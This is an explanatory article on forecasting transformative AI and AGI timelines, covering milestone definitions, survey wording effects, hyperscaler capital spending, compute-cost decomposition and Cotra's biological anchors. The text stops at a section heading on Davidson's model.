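# Timelines to transformative AI and the effect of investment on them

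## What an AI timeline forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as matching skilled professionals at office work or changing the economy as much as industrialisation did. Governments, companies and research funders use timelines to judge how soon they will need rules, safeguards or new skills. Forecasters survey researchers, combine bets on prediction markets, extrapolate trends in computing power and test scores, and build mathematical models of AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that estimates from all these methods have moved earlier over the past five years, but that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

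Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work. Forecasters who use the term often have different events in mind.

### A distribution rather than a date

A full timeline gives the forecaster's probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date. Plotted on a graph, these probabilities form a curve that starts near zero today and rises over time. The median date is where the curve crosses 50%. The quartiles are where it crosses 25% and 75%, and the distance between them is a rough measure of how unsure the forecaster is. The curve need not reach 100%, since the forecaster may think the milestone could never arrive.

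Few people have a probability in mind for every year, so researchers estimate the full curve from a few answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each consisting of a year and the probability of reaching the milestone by then. The team fitted a gamma distribution (a standard family of curves that start at zero and can have a long right tail) to the three points, then averaged the curves across respondents. The group's "median" is therefore the date at which the averaged probability reaches 50%, which may differ from a typical respondent's answer.

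Most timelines extend further after the median than before it. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the 10th percentile for the full automation of coding at a leading AI company at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. (Lifland has since moved the median earlier.) The range is longer on the late side because a future milestone cannot arrive in the past, whereas any of several obstacles could delay it by decades. The AI Futures Project adds that computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly the further ahead one looks, which spreads the same uncertainty over more years.

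With a curve of this shape, the most likely year (the mode) usually falls before the median, and the average falls after it. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, followed its modal year. At the time, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In early 2026, after the group released a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes this comparison. The forecasters had moved their medians later, but part of the reported shift came only from the change of statistic. Some of the articles also wrongly implied that the group had been confident of 2027.

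A headline year can also depend on a condition that the headline omits. In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, answered two linked questions about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the chance rises at a steady rate between those years. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but seven years is a fair indication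 of the error from ignoring the condition.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that when well-informed people continue to disagree, most of us should hold a broad timeline rather than a short or long one. A distribution that runs from next year to the end of the century still gives a meaningful probability to transformative AI arriving in the next few years, and a planner cannot ignore that possibility just because the median is later.

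### From money to economic effect

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. It depends on how many chips the developer runs, how fast they are and how long they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. Forecasters like training compute because they can count it and because capability has risen with it fairly regularly. It is still a crude guide to capability, since two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in what they can do.

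Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a model needed 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to reach a certain score last year, and new methods reach that score with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the methods have become three times as efficient. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, but Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little.

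Effective compute combines the two quantities by multiplication. A developer with ten times the training compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. The calculation needs a yardstick, because "three times as efficient" only has meaning relative to some level of capability that both recipes reach. In its 2026 update the AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale on which the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks, and assumes a straight-line relation to the logarithm of effective compute:

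ECI = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(effective compute)

On this assumption, every tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points. The group itself has growing doubts that one number for training compute can determine capability. One reason for doubt is that models now also perform better when they "think" longer before answering, which training compute does not measure.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so near the top that further progress no longer shows. One remedy is to merge many benchmarks, as the ECI does. Another is to use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes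 at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert a working day.

Each of these quantities affects the next. Money buys chips, data centres, electricity and staff. Chips supply the compute for training, experiments and serving customers. Compute and better methods raise capability. Capable models attract paying users, and the revenue helps pay for more chips.

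None of these links converts at a fixed rate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) says that the world's available compute is growing about threefold a year, while the stock of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20%. The price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip had risen by half over the previous seven months or so. When supply is that tight, part of any extra spending raises prices instead of buying more compute. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been with half the amount of each input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress least, but the estimates were fairly close together. Suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, so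 some had probably misread the question.

The last link, from capability to economic effect, may be the weakest. Wiblin describes a Stockholm café that an AI system manages for the company Andon Labs. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. But it also ordered 120 eggs, which the café cannot cook, and within two months the bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Running a business involves many loosely specified decisions that coding benchmarks don't test.

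Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, people build it into products and workflows. Finally, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. After American factories adopted electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since software can be distributed over existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

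### Choosing the milestone

Anyone who makes or judges a forecast must first specify which point on this chain it concerns. Seven milestones come up repeatedly. The oldest, transformative AI, goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Two come from the survey by Grace and colleagues and one from the LEAP panel. The AI Futures Project uses the other three in its models.

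| Milestone | What has to be true | Scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Concerns effect, not ability |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Includes physical tasks; feasibility is enough |
| Full automation of labour | Unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Includes physical occupations; feasibility is enough |
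| AGI (LEAP panel) | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Commercially available; costs at most five times as much as human labour |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding only; may use 5% of the company's compute |
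| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would prefer the AI to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | AI research only; must also qualify as an Automated Coder |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task | Test: can automate 95% of US remote jobs after three months' preparation |

Small details in these definitions change which systems qualify. A system that could do all office work at three times the cost of human staff would meet the LEAP panel's cost limit but not the one for HLMI. Even at a lower cost, it would not count as HLMI until robots could also do physical work such as wiring a house. A system that its developer kept for internal use could be a Superhuman AI Researcher but would not count as AGI for the panel, which requires a commercial product.

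Transformative AI is closest to what most people care about, but observers might recognise it only years afterwards, in growth statistics. Some forecasters make it more concrete by requiring a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. HLMI and full automation of labour leave little room for argument about partial success, but they are near the limit of what anyone can foresee. Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher come earlier in most forecasts and matter because they may speed up everything after them. However, outsiders can hardly observe them, because the test is what a company *would* prefer, and few companies will run the experiment.

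The choice of what to forecast should depend on the decision the forecast will inform. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying safety and security measures to capability, since a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely available, while labour and education policy can be tied to economic effects. They also warn that abilities relevant to cyberattacks or biological weapons may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. A security official is therefore better off forecasting the specific ability than AGI.

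The usual mistake at this step is to switch milestones partway through an argument. One sign of this is a forecast date that moves without any change in the evidence. Even careful institutions do this. The Forecasting Research Institute sets the bar for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional, but in a footnote to the same article it describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance", which is considerably harder. Prediction markets have a related problem. They need criteria that someone can verify, and these tend to be narrower and easier to meet than the general idea of AGI. A market's date for "AGI" may be early for that reason alone.

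### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

The survey by Grace and colleagues contains the best-known demonstration of how much wording matters. The team asked some respondents about HLMI, defined as a state in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about full automation of labour, the point at which the same holds for every occupation. The team told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

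The forecasts for tasks and occupations seem inconsistent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so this is not a fluke of one year. The researchers assigned the questions at random, which makes it unlikely that one group simply contained more sceptics. The forecasts start much closer together, reaching 10% in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Most of the disagreement is about how long it will take to automate the last of the work.

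Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they list several candidates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking through hard cases may have pushed their answers later. "Occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does. Some respondents may have pictured actual adoption despite the instruction. This last suggestion has some indirect support, because even Sarma and colleagues, who study such forecasts professionally, write that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment, although the question excludes it.

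The format of the question also affects the forecast. The survey gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The team could not tell which format was more accurate and gave them equal weight.

A gap this large between near-equivalent questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view, so it would be a mistake to pick whichever figure suits one's case. Forecasters can check their own views by answering both questions. If their dates are decades apart, they should be able to name the occupation that takes longest to automate and say which of its tasks machines still cannot do.

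### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional. The HLMI question's condition about scientific disruption is mild. It matters far more whether a forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it was long unclear about this. Its documents implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its authors assumed there would be none. Since its 2026 update, its forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to restrain it.

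To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs the probability that the condition holds and the probability of the milestone if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody deliberately slows development down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a deliberate slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

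The more useful version depends on the reader. A legislator considering restrictions needs the forecast without a slowdown, because a forecast that already assumes restrictions would make them look less necessary. Someone choosing a career or a pension wants the overall probability. Readers who compare one person's conditional date with another's unconditional date can mistake the difference for a disagreement about technology.

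### "AGI by 2027" as a checkable claim

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions each year and later grades them (Benaich, *The State of AI Report 2026*, 2026). One of the nine forecasts in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." That is harder to judge than others on the list, such as the forecast that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents. Vagueness also complicated the grading of a 2018 prediction that deep learning would go on dominating discussion "without major alternatives appearing". A year later, the report graded it a partial hit and remarked that it was not entirely clear how to evaluate the claim.

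Even the deadline needs work. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, before the next edition of the report does its grading, or before the year ends. The last reading is the most generous. For the milestone, the LEAP panel's definition is a reasonable choice, since it sets numerical bars for both performance and cost. The headline gives no probability, so the 10% below is only a placeholder. The restated claim might run:

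> There is a 10% probability that by 31 December 2027 a commercially available AI system will outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This forecast applies only if no government order or agreement among leading developers holds back the training or release of AI models before that date. The event counts as having happened if more than half of the LEAP panellists agree in January 2028 that such a system existed by the deadline.

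If a slowdown occurs, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong. A panel vote is a cheap test and close to the one LEAP uses, but it measures the systems only indirectly, through expert opinion. A stricter test would sample occupations, set AI systems and strong professionals the same tasks, have graders mark the results without knowing who produced them, and record the costs. That would be slow and expensive, and because of the word "every", a single occupation in which AI fell short could decide the outcome.

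The same headline becomes much more plausible if the milestone is Automated Coder. One of the AI Futures Project's rough methods puts that milestone in mid-2027, assuming that progress continues at three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*. The test would also have to change, because outside panellists cannot see how well a company's engineering work would continue without its human engineers. The company would have to publish that evidence or let an auditor collect it.

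## Measuring investment and the computing power it buys

Once the milestone is fixed, a forecast based on investment requires estimates of how much money companies put into AI and how much computing power that money buys. Nobody publishes either figure directly. Company accounts don't separate AI equipment from other equipment, and leading developers rarely disclose the compute used to build a model. Researchers estimate both figures from financial filings, satellite images of building sites and documents obtained by journalists. The resulting growth rates are fairly reliable, but estimates for a single model can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

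### Capital spending since 2022

Most estimates start from capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. A few "hyperscalers", the companies that run the world's largest data centres, do most of the buying. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these yearly totals:

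| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (expected) | $777 billion | +87% |

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Spending grew by an average of 38% a year from 2022 to 2025, but by 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, because it dipped before the boom. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* starts in 2023 and finds growth of about 70% a year.

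The companies' own plans for 2026 are slightly below Vanguard's figure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, a total of up to $740 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion, so the plans imply a rise of up to 80%.

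Epoch AI's total for 2025 is higher, at nearly $500 billion. It includes Oracle and counts finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Some companies include these leases in the capex they announce and others don't, so Epoch AI took both capex and finance leases from regulatory filings. A forecaster who used $410 billion for one year and Epoch AI's series for the next would overstate growth by about 20 percentage points.

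Capex is also an imperfect measure of AI investment. Amazon's total includes warehouses as well as data centres, and a list of four companies leaves out buyers such as SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026.

### Growth in money and growth in operations per dollar

Compute equals the money spent on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

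growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add, spending accounts for about three quarters of the combined growth and better chips for the rest.

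The close match is partly luck, since the figures cover different periods and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for the growth in training compute. Chip performance per dollar has also improved unevenly, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. A decomposition based on a single year could therefore attribute almost none of the growth to better hardware, or far too much.

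To estimate what one training run costs, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. On chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, at 25% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allow utilisation of 15% to 35% for this kind of training and prices from $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million.

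Growth rates are less sensitive than cost levels to how costs are measured. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compared estimates based on hardware prices with estimates based on cloud rental rates. The rental method gave costs about twice as high, which the researchers had expected because developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. But costs grew at similar rates under both methods, with the rental method showing growth of about 2.6-fold a year. That is slower than Epoch AI's current figure of 3.5-fold, so it would be unwise to treat either rate as constant.

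The same decomposition works for the whole industry. Capex growth of 70% a year, a factor of 1.7, multiplied by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth factor Epoch AI reports for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. The largest training runs have grown faster than this because developers have put more chips into each run and trained for longer, and because some developers have taken a growing share of the world's supply, which cannot continue indefinitely.

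Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. People sometimes use this figure in place of 1.49, but it reflects better algorithms as well as better chips. Multiplying it by algorithmic progress to get effective compute therefore counts that progress twice.

### Where a dollar goes

About 80 cents of each dollar spent on a new data centre pays for chips and other equipment, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Most of the rest pays for the building and the site. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt of power capacity, so a billion dollars buys 33 to 40 megawatts.

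A one-gigawatt site at full power uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $600 million at an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the site's equipment cost $20 billion to $24 billion and lasts five years, it loses $4 billion to $5 billion in value every year. Electricity is therefore a small part of the yearly cost, though a shortage of it can still delay a project.

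AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from the companies that own the data centres. They divide it between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024 from figures the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Its accounts also included $1 billion for research compute in 2024, as part of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which would bring 2024 spending to $2 billion on research compute and $5 billion on all R&D compute.

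The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or about 7% of its spending on compute. Another 27% went to serving users, and the remaining 66% to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The investor figures include projections for the last quarter and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

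Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs used 22.6% of that compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Companies that follow the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can see what has already worked. Of the two, only MiniMax's share fits this explanation, and three companies are too few to test it.

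The share for users varies more. At OpenAI it rose to about half in 2025, while at Anthropic it seems to have fallen. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remainder includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so not all of it is research.

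Final training runs take a small share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. If they all put half of their compute into R&D and a tenth of that into final runs, as OpenAI did, at most 2% or 3% of the world's AI computing goes to training released frontier models. This calculation combines figures from different years and assumes that OpenAI's split is typical, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

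### From a spending decision to a trained model

A decision to build a large new data centre leads to a released model after around three years. Epoch AI estimates that a site of roughly a gigawatt takes about 2.1 years to build. The chips must then be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company, took about three months to go from chip delivery to first revenue in early 2025, and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, and the model came out in February 2025.

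A single company can get computing power much faster by renting existing capacity than by building more. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, and the capacity was due to come online that month and the next, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). But the deal only moved existing chips from one developer to another, so construction matters more for a forecast about the whole industry.

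The $740 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 will affect models over several years. Chips installed in finished buildings this year can train models for release in 2027, while sites where work began this year will mostly affect models from 2029 onward. Forecasters who compare each year's capital spending with the same year's models will misjudge the link between them, and extra money approved today can do little to bring forward a milestone expected next year.

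### Evidence that compute improves models

Spending and capability have risen together, but this alone does not show that one causes the other. Research staff and data also grew over the same years, and methods improved. Greater capability in turn increases spending, because good models attract customers and investors. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it could rent far more compute.

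Epoch AI's trend figures show why it is hard to separate the effect of spending from the effect of new methods. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that technique gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI says training compute grew a steady fivefold a year throughout, so the new method probably explains much of the difference. Someone looking only at a chart of spending against test scores would attribute the whole difference to money.

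Scaling experiments are much better evidence, because the researchers choose the amount of compute themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many language models of the same general design while varying their size, their data and the compute used. They measured the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text. With the other factors well chosen, it followed a power law:

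loss ∝ compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

Every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Revenue and hype cannot explain that result. However, a lower loss does not necessarily make a system more useful, and the formula does not measure how much a given reduction is worth to an employer or a scientist.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more compute in initial training continues to improve frontier models, although a growing part of the gains comes from later refinement and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. In October 2026, Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's view deserves some weight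 because it can see its own experiments. But it named two causes together, and nobody outside the company can compare Argon with a version trained with less compute.

Total R&D compute is a better measure of a developer's investment than the compute used in final training runs, although outsiders can rarely estimate it for a single model. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Yet Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising at the time, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher. Tracking only final runs would therefore lead to the conclusion that OpenAI had made a better model with less investment.

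This is strong evidence that extra compute improves models when the method stays the same. The capability gain from the next billion dollars is far less certain, because the money also pays for experiments that change the method.

### How totals come out too high

The expense in a company's accounts is a safer measure of its investment in compute than its commitments. For Anthropic, that expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Tully adds up seven contracts in the company's filing to $630 billion, which would last 28 years at the second-quarter rate. The total is also a matter of judgement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts are also easy to leave. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion, but either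 company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so less than $4 billion is firm at any time.

Capacity figures can also mislead. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit. About half of OpenAI's compute that year served users. If final training runs still took a tenth of the rest, treating all the capacity as one training cluster would overstate the computing power used for those runs about twentyfold. Gigawatts also understate growth in computing power, since newer chips do more work with the same power. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2025, but its computing power quadrupled.

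Spending on AI is easy to double-count when companies buy from each other. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft's capex already includes the chips it rents out, so adding OpenAI's bill counts them again, and adding Nvidia's sales counts them a third time. The same problem arises when a supplier invests in its customer. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud within ten years. Some of Amazon's money will come back to it as revenue, so adding the two commitments to get $125 billion would count that part twice.

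To avoid counting the same spending twice, an analyst can measure it at a single point, either when someone buys the chips or when a developer rents them. An independent count of chips sold or gigawatts in operation is a useful check, since physical hardware is counted only once, even if several companies record revenue or expenses from it.

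## Working out how much sooner more spending brings a milestone

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts help decision-makers more when they answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change if investment rose or fell. A short formula gives a first answer. It uses the yearly growth in spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to calculate how long developers need to reach a chosen level of effective compute.

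### The formula

Suppose a milestone needs G times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Each year, spending on the largest run grows by a factor S, the operations a dollar buys by a factor H, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor A. Effective compute is the product of the three quantities, so after T years it has grown by (S × H × A)<sup>T</sup>. Setting that equal to G and taking logarithms gives:

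T = ln G ÷ ln(S × H × A)

For example, a milestone might need a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute, with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold. If spending stays flat, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year. The wait is the natural logarithm of 1,000 divided by that of 4.2, which is 6.91/1.44, or 4.8 years.

| Spending on the largest run | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to the milestone | Cost of the final run compared with today's |
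|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4.2-fold | 4.8 | Same |
| Doubles every year | 8.4-fold | 3.2 | 9.5 times |
| Triples every year | 12.6-fold | 2.7 | 20 times |
| Grows tenfold every year | 42-fold | 1.8 | 70 times |

Doubling the budget every year saves 1.6 years compared with flat spending. Tripling it every year saves only another half-year, and the final run costs twice as much as with doubling. Each increase in spending growth saves less time than the last because better hardware and algorithms would have provided much of the progress anyway.

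A one-off increase in spending has a smaller effect than faster growth. If a company multiplies its budget by k once and then returns to its old growth rate, it reaches the milestone ln k ÷ ln(S × H × A) years sooner. For a company that already doubles its spending every year, one extra doubling brings the milestone about four months sooner, and a one-off cut by half delays it by the same amount.

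The formula also assumes that spending adds computing power immediately. It takes about three years to get from a decision to build a large data centre to a released model, so extra construction approved today could not bring a milestone forward to 2.7 years from now.

Measured growth in spending is faster than in most of these examples. At Epoch AI's rates, spending grows 3.5-fold a year and hardware improves 1.49-fold. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, a 1,000-fold gain takes 2.5 years, compared with 4.6 years if spending stopped growing.

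The rate of algorithmic progress is less certain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes a rate of fivefold a year in early 2026. Growth in spending brings a 1,000-fold gain about 2.5 years sooner at the lower rate but only 1.3 years sooner at the higher one, because faster algorithmic progress shortens the wait even without more spending.

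### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, which Cotra described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

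Cotra first asked how many operations it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several reasonable answers, which Cotra called anchors. Epoch AI lists their median values and the weight each received:

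| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of up to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
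| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of up to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The horizon is how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Training takes more computation when the horizon is longer because each lesson does, and Cotra considered the horizon's length the largest source of uncertainty. Some other inputs were very rough. For the evolution anchor, for example, she assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

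Cotra then asked when a developer could afford such a run. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Combined, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

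Cotra combined the weighted requirements with the compute affordable in each year, which gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). The revised forecast gives a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 (Cotra, 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*).

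Most of the change had little to do with money. Cotra had originally pictured a system that could do nearly everything remote workers do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could quickly develop the rest. That lowered the model size required and made short training horizons more plausible, since programming gives quick feedback. Benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecasters expected.

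Cotra also listed spending as a reason for the revision, but further down the list. The 2020 report had extended past trends, whereas Cotra now expected investment in research to rise as AI products earned money. Cotra separately corrected the price of computing, since a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much useful computing as the report assumed. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold error accounts for about two and a half years, or a quarter of the ten-year shift. This estimate is rough because the reasons overlap.

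Spending had a clearer effect on the shape of the forecast after the median. Cotra's probability rises by 15 percentage points in the four years from 2036 to 2040, but by only 10 points in the following decade. When readers questioned the sudden slowdown, Cotra answered that the spending boom could not continue for long without producing transformative AI. Once budgets were enormous, they would grow more slowly, and each further year would add less to the chance of success.

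### Davidson's model of investment and automation

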